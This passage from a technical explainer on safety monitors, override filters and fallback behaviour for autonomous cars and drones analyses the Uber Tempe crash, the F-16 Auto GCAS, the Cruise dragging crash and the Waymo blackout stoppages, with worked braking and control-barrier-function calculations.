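The localized monitor came close to its target and did much better than the models' own answers. But it raised an alarm on about half of the safe plans, so a car that braked for every alarm would make little progress.

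The guarantee does not limit false alarms, and it does not apply to each kind of scene separately. It may not apply to this experiment at all, because Marques and colleagues acknowledge that successive images from one drive are correlated and that the test scenarios differ from the calibration scenarios, and either is enough to break exchangeability. The effect appears in the middle rows of the table, where the single threshold missed about twice as many unsafe plans as it should have, despite nominally having the same 10 per cent guarantee as the localized one.

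The miss rate also counts images rather than crashes. A monitor that misses the first image of a dangerous approach may catch the fifth, though perhaps too late for the vehicle to stop. Or the missed images may all come from a few approaches that the monitor never catches.

### The one-second delay in Tempe

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 shows what can happen when designers reduce false alarms by delaying the car's response. The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash from the car's data. The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour at night, and the woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

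| Seconds before impact | What the software registered |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects her and classifies her as a vehicle, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects an unknown object, which the software treats as stationary |
| 4.2 | A vehicle, at first stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, at first stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
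| 1.5 | An unknown object partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path; the one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | The delay ends; an alert sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly failed to register that the pedestrian was moving steadily across the road. The design also didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Together these faults used up 4.4 seconds before any alarm.

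The software then held back the brakes for another second, as it did in any emergency, so that it could recheck the hazard or the human operator could take over. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or for increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. Uber told investigators that it was concerned about false alarms causing extreme manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake fully only if that could still prevent the collision, not merely to soften it.

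Removing the delay alone would not have helped much. Uber limited how fast braking could build up, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed from 39 miles an hour to between 30 and 35. After the crash, Uber abolished the delay, raised the build-up limit to 20 metres per second cubed and allowed full braking to soften a collision. With all three changes, the car would have hit at between 20 and 25 miles an hour, with roughly a third of the energy of the actual impact.

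The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. She was streaming a video on her phone and had looked away for about five of the last six seconds. The investigators accepted that a brief suppression of braking "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system still under development. They objected to combining it with a design that would not soften a crash, and to Uber removing another layer of protection by switching off Volvo's own emergency braking. The delay made sense only if an attentive person was there to use it, and Uber had recently cut the crew from two operators to one.

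Uber later reported that removing the delay had not increased false alarms. By then it was testing its cars at no more than 25 miles an hour. At that speed a car needs much less room to stop, so a monitor can wait longer for better evidence.

### Easing off before braking

A car that stays at full speed while its monitor confirms a danger has less distance left to stop. In a staged response, the car instead slows gently while the monitor gathers evidence. It might ease off the accelerator at a low danger score, brake lightly at a moderate one, and brake fully only at a high one.

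Take a car at 20 metres per second that needs two seconds to confirm a hazard. In the staged version, it slows at 1 metre per second squared for the first second and at 3 for the next, then brakes at 7. (The figures ignore the delay before the brakes bite.)

| Response | Distance to stop | Speed lost if the alarm proves false after two seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Full braking at once | 29 m | 14 m/s |
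| Staged | 55 m | 4 m/s |
| Wait two seconds, then brake fully | 69 m | None |

If the hazard is 55 metres away, the car that responds in stages barely stops in time, while the car that waited hits the hazard at nearly 14 metres per second. But each false alarm slows the staged car by 4 metres per second, or 9 miles an hour.

Evidence from Tesla suggests that drivers can mostly tolerate slowdowns of that size. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers 695,000 cars and lists about 25,900 incidents and no crashes. According to *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026), drivers using cruise control or other driver assistance described losing 10 to 20 miles an hour at highway speed, and emergency braking was not involved. Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026) reports that the regulator saw little risk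 of rear-end collisions. Zoox had four collisions among only 258 vehicles, but the comparison is not a fair one because the Teslas had drivers who could press the accelerator and were mostly on different roads.

Volvo's emergency system also warns first and brakes later. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the Tempe crash, varying the pedestrian's speed and angle. The warning came 2.5 seconds before impact and the braking at 1.4 seconds. The car avoided her in 17 versions, partly because slowing gave her time to get clear, and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and no reaction from the driver.

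The conformal rule can supply a threshold for each stage. With the 99 examples above, the car could ease off at the lowest score on the list and brake lightly at the fifth lowest. About 1 per cent of dangers would score below the first threshold. Marques and colleagues suggest another trigger, the cases where their monitor cannot rule out either answer. A car could respond more gently to these than to a clear "unsafe". That would not be enough to fix their present monitor, because even if every undecided case was a safe plan, the Qwen version would still have given a clear "unsafe" for about 7 per cent of the safe plans.

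An unstable classification could be a reason to slow down. In Tempe, 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres from the point of collision, and its software was about to start switching between "vehicle" and "unknown". Braking from there at only 3 metres per second squared, after a delay of 0.3 seconds, would have stopped the car in about 73 metres. A car that braked for every uncertain object would be slow and irritating, so a designer would probably have it ease off the accelerator first and brake only if the uncertainty lasted.

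A staged response takes time, and a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van may leave none. As the car nears the last moment when full braking can still prevent a collision, the safety layer has to brake fully on evidence that, a few seconds earlier, would have justified only easing off the accelerator.

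## Overriding the primary controller

When the monitor raises an alarm, the safety layer has to change the command that reaches the brakes or motors. A Simplex layer hands complete control to the backup controller. A *filter* changes the primary controller's command only as much as safety requires. Hobbs and colleagues call this kind of layer an active set invariance filter. They try both methods on a simple vehicle that is heading straight for a wall and can accelerate or brake at no more than 1 metre per second squared.

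### A switch and a filter at the same wall

Let *D* be the distance to the wall, *v* the speed towards it and *u* the acceleration, which runs from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full acceleration). Full braking stops the vehicle in *v*²/2 metres. While the vehicle is moving towards the wall, its safe set (the states from which it can still avoid a crash) is therefore

*h* = 2*D* − *v*² ≥ 0

The vehicle starts at rest, 1.75 metres from the wall. Its primary controller commands full acceleration the whole time, and the layer updates ten times a second.

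At each update, the switch predicts the state a tenth of a second later and checks whether *h* would still be at least zero. After 1.3 seconds, the vehicle is moving at 1.3 metres per second with 0.905 metres left, and it would need 0.845 metres to stop under full braking. One more step of acceleration would leave 0.77 metres, but the vehicle would then need 0.98 metres to stop. The switch therefore rejects the command, and *u* jumps from 1 to −1.

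A filter limits how fast the vehicle may approach the edge of the safe set. The command must satisfy

d*h*/d*t* + α(*h*) ≥ 0

where α is a function that is zero when *h* is zero and increases with *h*. Deep inside the safe set, α(*h*) is large, so *h* may fall quickly. At the edge α(*h*) is zero, so *h* cannot fall any further and the vehicle cannot leave the set. If some available command satisfies this condition in every safe state, *h* is a *control barrier function*.

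For the wall, *D* shrinks at the rate *v* and *v* grows at the rate *u*, so d*h*/d*t* is −2*v*(1 + *u*). Choosing α(*h*) = *kh*, where *k* is a positive number, turns the condition into a limit on the acceleration:

*u* ≤ *kh*/(2*v*) − 1

The filter then finds the *u* that minimises (*u* − *u*<sub>des</sub>)², subject to this limit and to −1 ≤ *u* ≤ 1. If *u* is the only command, the filter passes *u*<sub>des</sub> through when it is permitted and otherwise uses the limit. If the vehicle can also steer, the filter has to solve a quadratic program, a standard optimisation that minimises a squared distance subject to linear limits.

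The table shows the acceleration that each method allows at 1 metre per second, when the primary controller commands full acceleration.

| Distance to wall | *h* | Switch | Filter, *k* = 1 | Filter, *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.0 m | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 0.7 m | 0.4 | −1 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 0.5 m | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A metre from the wall, the filter with *k* = 1 is braking at half strength, while the switch still allows full acceleration. In the run from 1.75 metres, the filter starts to reduce the acceleration after about 0.66 seconds, and the vehicle never exceeds about 0.83 metres per second. A larger *k* makes the filter act later and more sharply. Hobbs and colleagues describe the filter as minimally invasive, meaning that it picks the nearest permitted command at each instant. With a small *k*, it can still interfere for much longer than a switch would.

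### Safe sets calculated before or during the trip

The formula for *h* above defines an *explicit* safe set. An engineer works out the formula in advance, and the vehicle's computer only has to insert the current distance and speed. An *implicit* safe set has no formula, so the computer tests each state by simulating the backup manoeuvre.

For the wall, the simulation applies full braking and checks that the vehicle never reaches the wall. It also checks that the vehicle ends in a *backup set*, a small set of states in which it can stay safe indefinitely. Here, that set contains every state in which the vehicle is stationary or moving away from the wall. Without this second check, a five-second simulation would not show that the vehicle stays safe after those five seconds. In Hobbs and colleagues' simulations, the explicit and implicit versions of each method kept the vehicle within nearly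 the same region.

Most real vehicles are too complicated for a large explicit set, so engineers often combine the two approaches. They calculate a backup set in advance and simulate a path to it during the trip. A larger backup set is harder to calculate but allows a shorter, more accurate simulation.

The software that proposes the backup path does not have to be verified if a verified checker tests each path. For example, a neural network can suggest an escape path at every update, which the checker then simulates. If the path passes, the safety layer stores it. If the next suggestion fails, the vehicle follows the stored path, which still ends in the backup set. This guarantee depends on the surroundings behaving as predicted, so it can fail if, for example, a pedestrian steps onto the stored path.

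### A filter for small computers

A filter can also use an implicit safe set, but this takes a lot of computation. The computer must calculate how the current command would shift every later point on the simulated backup path. If the vehicle's state has *n* variables, this takes *n* equations for the path and another *n*² for the shifts. The computer then solves a quadratic program with a separate constraint for each point it checks.

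van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*, replace this optimisation with a formula. They restrict the layer's choice to mixtures of the primary command and the backup command *u*<sub>b</sub>:

*u* = (1 − *μ*)*u*<sub>des</sub> + *μu*<sub>b</sub>

The mixing parameter *μ* runs from 0 (the primary controller alone) to 1 (the backup alone). Each point on the backup path gives a condition of the form *a* + *bμ* ≥ 0, where *a* and *b* are numbers the computer has already calculated. Wherever *b* is positive, *μ* must be at least −*a*/*b*. The computer sets *μ* to the largest of these values, or to zero if they are all negative.

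Because the layer now compares only two commands, it needs 3*n* equations instead of *n* + *n*² for a model with *n* variables. The paper's aircraft model has eight variables, so it needs 24 equations instead of 72. A drone model with twelve would need 36 instead of 156. The formula also removes the need for optimisation software, which van Wijk and colleagues say certification requirements may rule out.

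The saving comes with a narrower choice of commands. In the wall example this rules out nothing, because every acceleration between −1 and 1 is a mixture of full acceleration and full braking (−0.5 corresponds to *μ* = 0.75). But an aircraft has separate commands for rolling and pulling up, and the formula uses the same mixing proportion for both. If the aircraft needs most of the backup's roll, it also gets most of the backup's pull, even when a better combination exists.

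In a simulation, the method kept the aircraft inside a geofence (a virtual boundary) and let it fly smoothly along it. An older method, which mixes the two commands using a hand-tuned function instead, also kept the aircraft inside but made it roll back and forth. Both of the paper's tests are simulations, so they do not show how well the formula works on a real aircraft that differs from its model.

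### Switching back and forth

The simple switch works badly close to the wall. The layer brakes the vehicle to 0.2 metres per second, 8 centimetres from the wall. Another tenth of a second of acceleration would then be safe, so the primary controller regains control and accelerates, and one step later the layer brakes again. The vehicle ends up alternating between full acceleration and full braking within a centimetre of the wall.

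Engineers call this *chatter*. It wears out actuators and is unpleasant for passengers. A filter reduces it by changing the command gradually. Another remedy is hysteresis, where the layer takes over at one value of *h* and returns control only at a higher one. That higher value needs to be chosen carefully. At the wall, full braking keeps *h* constant until the vehicle stops, so the layer would not return control until the vehicle had started to back away.

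### Returning control too early

An *unlatched* layer returns control as soon as the monitor's alarm condition clears. A *latched* layer keeps control until a separate release condition is met, such as a fixed time passing, the vehicle reaching a particular state or a human operator giving approval.

In the robotaxi example, the car can stop in a much shorter distance once it has slowed to walking pace, so an unlatched collision checker may no longer detect a danger. The planner, which still classifies the pedestrian as roadside clutter, then accelerates towards her again. A better release condition would require that she has left the car's path or that the planner's object list now includes her. But if the car waits too long for this evidence, it becomes an obstacle to other traffic in the lane.

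Hobbs and colleagues distinguish recovery controllers, which return control to the primary controller as soon as possible, from reversionary controllers, which complete the task with lower performance. A recovery controller is suited to a brief error. If the planner keeps making the same mistake, returning control to it only repeats the emergency, and the car needs a reversionary controller that can end the trip.

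### When no command is permitted

Suppose the barrier condition for a pedestrian ahead requires *u* to be at most −0.5, while the condition for a lorry close behind requires it to be at least −0.2. No command satisfies both, so the optimisation has no solution. The software must have a plan for this case, and Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller ready, even in a layer that normally filters commands.

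One way to resolve a conflict is to rank the limits. The Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture, a network of separate monitors and backup controllers for aircraft, deals with the most critical violation first, as a human pilot would. A drone about to hit the ground and cross a geofence would therefore avoid the ground first, and might cross the geofence as a result. A single integrated controller could look for a climbing turn that avoids both. It would perform better but take more time and money to build, and separate modules are easier to verify.

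The ranking is harder for a car with a pedestrian ahead and a lorry behind, because either collision could kill someone. The layer has to compare how probable each collision is and how much harm it would likely cause, as it does when setting the alarm threshold.

### Weak brakes and wrong models

The barrier function 2*D* − *v*² includes the speed, which braking changes directly, so the filter can enforce the barrier condition by adjusting *u*. The function also respects the actuator's limits, since full braking always satisfies the condition inside the safe set. The distance *D* alone would not work as the barrier function, even for a car with unlimited brakes. *D* shrinks at the rate *v* whatever the current acceleration, so *u* would not appear in the barrier condition and the filter would have nothing to adjust.

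That holds only if the brakes are as strong as the formula assumes. If they deliver 0.8 metres per second squared instead of 1, the vehicle with the switch hits the wall at about 0.5 metres per second. The vehicle with the *k* = 1 filter would still stop before the wall, because the filter starts braking much earlier. But a small *k* is not a dependable safety margin, because a larger error could exceed it.

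A more reliable remedy is to account for the error when defining the safe set. If the designer assumes that the brakes deliver at least 0.8, the safe set becomes 1.6*D* − *v*² ≥ 0 and the layer acts earlier. More generally, a *robust* control barrier function requires the barrier condition to hold for every disturbance within a stated range, such as every gust up to a certain strength. Hobbs and colleagues show that for many such ranges the computer needs to check only the extreme cases.

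### How the F-16 pulls itself up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which saved the unconscious student pilot over Arizona in May 2016, is a Simplex layer with an implicit safe set. It is designed to stop pilots from flying into terrain, which accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot fatalities according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

The system predicts the path the jet would take if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at five times the force of gravity. It compares this path with a stored terrain map, plus a safety buffer. If the path meets the buffered terrain, the system carries out the manoeuvre at once and returns control as soon as the jet will clear the ground.

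In the Arizona dive, voice warnings sounded in the cockpit, but the student could not respond. Service to America Medals, an awards programme, describes what appears to be the same flight, with the jet in a 55-degree dive and the pilot regaining consciousness as the system raised the nose. Popular Science reports two other saves, in which the system acted at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped recover the aircraft.

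The system intervenes late because fighter pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose, and acting much earlier would interrupt attacks that the pilot had under control. Air & Space Forces Magazine described an early save in which the system pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing attack a split second before impact.

The designers therefore ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. In a 1995 study of how late an automatic recovery should begin, pilots dived at the ground at various speeds and angles and started to recover when they felt they had to. From the results, engineers decided that an automatic recovery would not annoy pilots if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. At 400 knots, a jet covers about 300 metres in that time.

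Pilots' trust mattered because they can switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off and lose its protection. Pilots can also interrupt a recovery, start one by hand, or choose a mode with smaller buffers for low-level flying. Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch increased pilots' trust.

The system also blocks its own manoeuvre in some conditions, including landing, aerial refuelling, flight too slow for a pull-up, and the failure of a part it depends on. With a faulty navigation unit, for example, the system might roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground.

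The Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped to develop Auto GCAS, credits it with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, most recently in July 2020. This official count comes from an article that the Air Force Safety Center dates to 1 July 2021, so the total may be higher now. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will also fit the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers.

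### What changes on a city street

The F-16 can locate the ground using a stored map because terrain is fixed. A robotaxi has to detect pedestrians with learned perception and predict where they will go. Even if it simulates the backup manoeuvre correctly, the simulation may put a pedestrian in the wrong place or omit one.

A single manoeuvre is also enough for the F-16 because pulling up takes it away from the terrain. Choosing a manoeuvre is harder when the danger is another aircraft, and the related Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System considers nine. On a street, braking may cause a rear-end collision, and swerving may endanger a cyclist. Even a successful stop can leave the car in a dangerous place, so driverless cars need a separate plan for pulling over.

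The late trigger doesn't transfer easily either. Engineers know how an F-16 responds to a pull-up command, but a car's stopping distance can more than double on ice. The F-16's system also stays inactive during landing, when the jet is supposed to be close to the ground. A robotaxi spends its whole trip within a few metres of things it could hit, so its safety layer can't avoid false alarms by switching off near them.

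## Choosing a fallback for a driverless car

A driverless car that can't continue its trip has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that SAE International's definition requires only a "stable stopped" condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The remaining risk need not be minimal in any objective sense. A car parked in a driveway meets that definition, and a car stopped in the middle lane of a freeway arguably does too.

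The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has pushed for four years to add a minimum standard to the definition. He argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car that pauses in a live lane to await remote help, where a human driver would not pause, arguably belongs at Level 3, not Level 4.

### Where to stop

The safest places to stop usually take the most driving to reach, so the choice depends on which parts of the car still work.

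| Fallback | What must still work | Danger left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | One brake unit, enough steering to hold the lane, and a basic computer that can follow a stored path | Traffic from behind, a blocked lane, passengers stepping out among moving cars |
| Stop on the shoulder | Brakes, steering, path planning, and sensors that cover the road ahead, the shoulder and any lane the car must cross | Fast traffic passing close by, debris or parked vehicles on the shoulder |
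| Leave the road at the next safe place | Everything needed for ordinary driving at a lower speed, including sensing at junctions | A second fault on the way, then little danger once parked |
| Continue slowly | The same, for the rest of the trip | A second fault, and faster traffic coming up behind |

A car that continues slowly has not yet reached a minimal risk condition, because it is still moving. The longer it drives, the more likely a second fault becomes. If the remaining equipment fails on average once every 1,000 hours, the chance of a failure is one in 30,000 during a two-minute drive to an exit and one in 1,000 during an hour's drive to a depot.

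Cruise, a robotaxi company, ranked faults by how well the car could still drive, according to a technical report it commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent (Cruise, 2024). With the mildest faults, the car finished its shift. With somewhat worse ones, it returned to the depot under stricter limits or pulled over. If the car lost part of its main driving system, a secondary system slowed it gradually and steered it clear of places such as junctions. If it lost the whole main system, it stopped quickly in its lane.

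The next table applies the same approach to particular roads. It is illustrative, and a real table would need measured figures for each car.

| Fault | Road and speed | Traffic | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two overlapping sensors fails | City street, 25 mph | Any | Return to the depot at reduced speed |
| Long-range forward sensor fails | Freeway, 65 mph | Flowing | Slow to suit the remaining range and take the next exit |
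| Long-range forward sensor fails | Freeway, 5 mph | Jammed | Move with the queue to the next exit |
| Sensor covering the next lane fails | Freeway, middle lane, 65 mph | Busy | Stay in lane, ease off, and change lanes only if other sensors confirm a gap |
| One of two brake units fails | City street, 25 mph | Any | Stop at the nearest clear kerb, because another failure could leave no brakes |
| Main computer fails, backup can steer | City street, 25 mph | Any | Slow gradually, clear the junction and stop |
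| Whole main driving system fails | Any | Any | Stop in lane with hazard lights on |
| Collision, and a person may be under the car | Any | Any | Stay still and call for help |

### A lidar failure on a wet freeway

Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 29 metres per second (65 miles an hour) in the right-hand lane of a wet freeway when its long-range lidar fails. The brakes, steering and computers still work. The lidar could detect a stationary object 200 metres ahead, but the cameras and radar can reliably detect one only within 60 metres. There is a shoulder beside the lane and an exit 1.2 kilometres ahead.

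With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 4 metres per second squared, the car needs about 120 metres to stop, twice the distance its sensors now cover. To be able to stop within 60 metres, it must slow to 20 metres per second (45 miles an hour). Slowing to that speed at 2 metres per second squared takes 4.5 seconds and 110 metres. The lidar scanned that stretch of road just before it failed, so the car should already have detected any stationary object there.

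Stopping in the lane would remove the danger from objects ahead but create a worse danger from traffic behind. According to research cited by Exponent, drivers take about two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. A driver who approaches at 29 metres per second, reacts after 2.5 seconds and brakes at 4 metres per second squared must notice a stationary car from 178 metres away to stop in time. If the robotaxi is moving at 20 metres per second, the same driver needs only 33 metres to match its speed.

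The robotaxi should continue to the exit, which is only a minute away at 20 metres per second. Stopping on the shoulder would get it out of the lane but leave its passengers beside fast traffic. If something else fails on the way to the exit, the car can still pull onto the shoulder.

The shoulder would be the better choice if heavy rain cut the range of the remaining sensors to 30 metres. The car could then travel no faster than about 13.6 metres per second, less than half the speed of the traffic behind it. The shoulder might also be better if the next exit were 10 kilometres away, since the car would have to drive for more than eight minutes with a much shorter sensor range.

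### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

In this crash, the fallback caused further injury. At about 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light in San Francisco. After the light turned green, a pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against her signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

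The robotaxi's software had correctly classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan. It checked whether either would cross the robotaxi's path, but not whether they might hit each other. The table combines Exponent's timeline with details that Koopman drew from the two investigation reports.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph without braking |
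| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.5 metres from the point of impact |
| −0.41 | The robotaxi's collision checker predicts a collision |
| −0.25 | The software sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
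| 3.8 | A wheel slips because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car's video and audio |
| 5.8 | The mismatch between wheel speeds registers as a fault and triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

Accounts differ on whether the robotaxi could have avoided the first impact. Exponent calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented it, but its summary describes the collision as possibly unavoidable and suggests that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. Koopman says the car would have had enough time to avoid her if its software had responded as soon as she landed in the lane. He also criticises the car for accelerating earlier, while she was crossing in front of it.

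Exponent explains the second movement much more clearly. After a collision, the software estimated the point of impact from where nearby objects had been just before it. The pedestrian was so low and close that the car's body hid all but one raised leg from the lidar, so the software placed her at the side of the car. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact triggered a less severe response, in which the car moved to the outermost lane and stopped.

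The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the position as a place to stop. If the software had located the impact correctly, or if the map had been correct, the car would probably have stayed where it was. Exponent found no sign of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The car's wide-angle left side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop, but the software neither classified nor tracked them.

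On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit, partly because, it said, the company had failed to disclose the dragging. Cruise filed a recall of 950 vehicles on 7 November. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the closing summary of the regulator's investigation, Cruise said that a car with the new software "would have remained stationary" in the same crash. In a statement carried by Autonomous Vehicle International, Cruise said it had installed the update on its supervised test fleet. The company later ceased operations, so the update never built up a long record of driverless use on public roads.

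### Finding the people before moving

After a collision, a car should determine where everyone nearby is before it moves again. If its software was tracking a pedestrian just before the impact and can't find her afterwards, it should assume she may be under the car. A bump, a slipping wheel or a leg visible in a side camera would be a further reason to stay still.

Moving the car, like cutting a drone's motors, is the irreversible action, so it needs stronger evidence than staying still. A car that stays still can pull over a minute later. The system should therefore need strong evidence that the space under and around the car is clear before it moves, but it should not need strong evidence that someone is trapped to stay still.

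Koopman argues that the Cruise car should have required at least an override from remote staff before moving again. It moved a twentieth of a second after stopping and was already pulling over when the staff connected about three seconds later. The car sent them a three-second video clip that covered only the collision. Remote approval works only if the car waits for it and sends views that show the ground around the wheels.

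Waiting is also risky, especially on a freeway, where a car behind may hit the stopped one. The stopped car can reduce this risk by turning on its hazard lights and immediately calling emergency services. A general preference for clearing the lane doesn't justify moving over an area the car can't inspect, though there may be rare exceptions, such as when the car is on a railway crossing and a train is approaching.

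### When hundreds of cars use the same fallback

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled traffic lights. Videos showed robotaxis from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, stuck at junctions with their hazard lights on. Fortune (2025) reports that some stopped in the middle of junctions, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

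According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but occasionally requests a confirmation check from remote staff. During a Saturday power outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but a surge of requests created a backlog that delayed answers and added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution early in its deployment and said they had worked in smaller outages.

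For a single car at a dark junction, waiting for advice is a cautious fallback. If 500 cars each stop for ten minutes once every 500 hours, and the stops are independent, on average less than one car is stopped in the city at any moment. During a power cut the stops are no longer independent, because every car in the area has the same reason to stop.

A queue can then grow quickly. Suppose 40 remote workers are free and each check takes a minute. If 50 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by ten a minute and reaches 300 cars after half an hour. A new request then waits about seven and a half minutes for a worker. Meanwhile, the waiting cars block other traffic, including other robotaxis. Smith noticed this in images of the outage and suggests that staff may need to release particular cars first to clear the rest. That is difficult if the system treats every car separately.

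The Voice of San Francisco counts almost 1,600 stoppages, while SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. These numbers are more plausible as counts of stoppages than of cars, because Waymo had only hundreds of cars in the city and one car could stop several times.

SFCTA's summary of a March 2026 public hearing also lists at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car manually. At least three cars got in the way of emergency crews. They held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed fire crews called to two fires, including the one at the substation that had caused the outage. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative described the obstruction of first responders as a "small number of instances". Three is few compared with 1,600 stoppages, but a stationary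 car that blocks an ambulance can cause a death without hitting anyone.

Waymo suspended the service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to depots in waves. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that service resumed a day later. Parking the fleet was better than leaving each car to wait at its junction, but Waymo did so only after the streets had jammed.

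### What remote staff could and could not do

Waymo's remote assistance agents give advice but do not drive. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a separate US-based response team could move a stopped vehicle. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), this team also deals with the police after collisions and arranges towing. Most remote staff could therefore confirm that a junction was safe to cross, but they could not drive a stuck car out of an ambulance's way.

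There were also few agents for the number of cars. Waymo (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles as of 17 February, or one for every 43. That may be enough on an ordinary day, when few cars need help at once. Waymo has not disclosed how many agents were available to San Francisco during the outage. City staff had trouble reaching the company, and SFCTA records that one response took almost an hour.

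Remote help also depends on a working connection. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic lights. Smith speculates that some cars could not receive advice, or that their software rejected the advice they received. Waymo's account mentions only the backlog. Whichever explanation is right, a fallback for a power cut should not rely on a network that the power cut may also disable.

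Remote assistants may also give bad advice. Senator Markey's office (2026) questioned seven companies about remote assistance and reports that all seven claimed their cars would ignore dangerous instructions. The office says an NTSB investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this. The safety layer therefore has to check remote advice as it would a command from the planner, but if it rejects too much good advice, the car stays stuck.

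After the outage, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. At the hearing, it also described more training for the staff who answer its emergency hotline and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. The software change reduces the number of requests, which matters more than answering each one slightly faster. It also makes the cars rely more on their own perception at junctions, so fewer blocked streets could come with a higher risk of collisions. Waymo's post gives no figures for either effect.

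Information about power cuts would not help with every mass stoppage. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports that more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show on 4 July 2026 and blocked parking for hours. In a letter to the state, the mayor wrote that robotaxis had also stopped in travel lanes and trapped shuttle buses. The president of the local firefighters' union described a long line of robotaxis in which one confused car at the front stops all those behind it.

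A fleet needs limits that no single car can set. The operator could restrict how many cars enter a crowded area and send the rest away while there is still a clear route out. Each car also needs a fallback that works without instructions from the operator, such as stopping at the kerb before a junction when its software can't confirm that the way across is clear. If stopped robotaxis already fill the kerb, the next car needs somewhere else to go, so the operator has to track the available space as well as the cars.

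## Choosing a fallback for a drone and getting flights approved

A drone can hover only until its battery runs out, so it cannot stop and wait as a car can at the kerb. Its only lasting minimal risk condition is on the ground, and the ground below may be a motorway or a school playground. The designer therefore has to plan where the drone will come down and how hard it will land, and an aviation authority usually has to accept that plan before deliveries over a town can begin.

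### Six ways to respond to a fault

| Fallback | Height needed | Energy needed | Control link | Navigation needed | Danger left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hover | Clear of obstacles | Full flight power | None | Position and height | The battery runs down |
| Return home | Above everything on the route | Enough for the trip, the wind and the landing | None, if the route is on board | Position throughout | Other aircraft, or a second fault on the way |
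| Land at once | Any | Enough for the descent | None | Height, and a view of the ground | People or traffic below |
| Fly on with a failed motor | Enough to recover from the first lurch | More than normal flight | None | Motion sensors, plus position to reach a landing site | Another motor failure |
| Open a parachute | Above a minimum | Only the trigger's own battery | None, if automatic | Detection of the fall | Drift, and a softer impact |
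| Terminate the flight | Any, over an empty area | None | None, if automatic | Position relative to the boundary | An uncontrolled fall |

Terminating a flight means stopping the motors so that the drone falls in an area known to be empty instead of flying away. Like opening a parachute, it is irreversible, so a designer would normally have the drone try the other fallbacks first if there is time.

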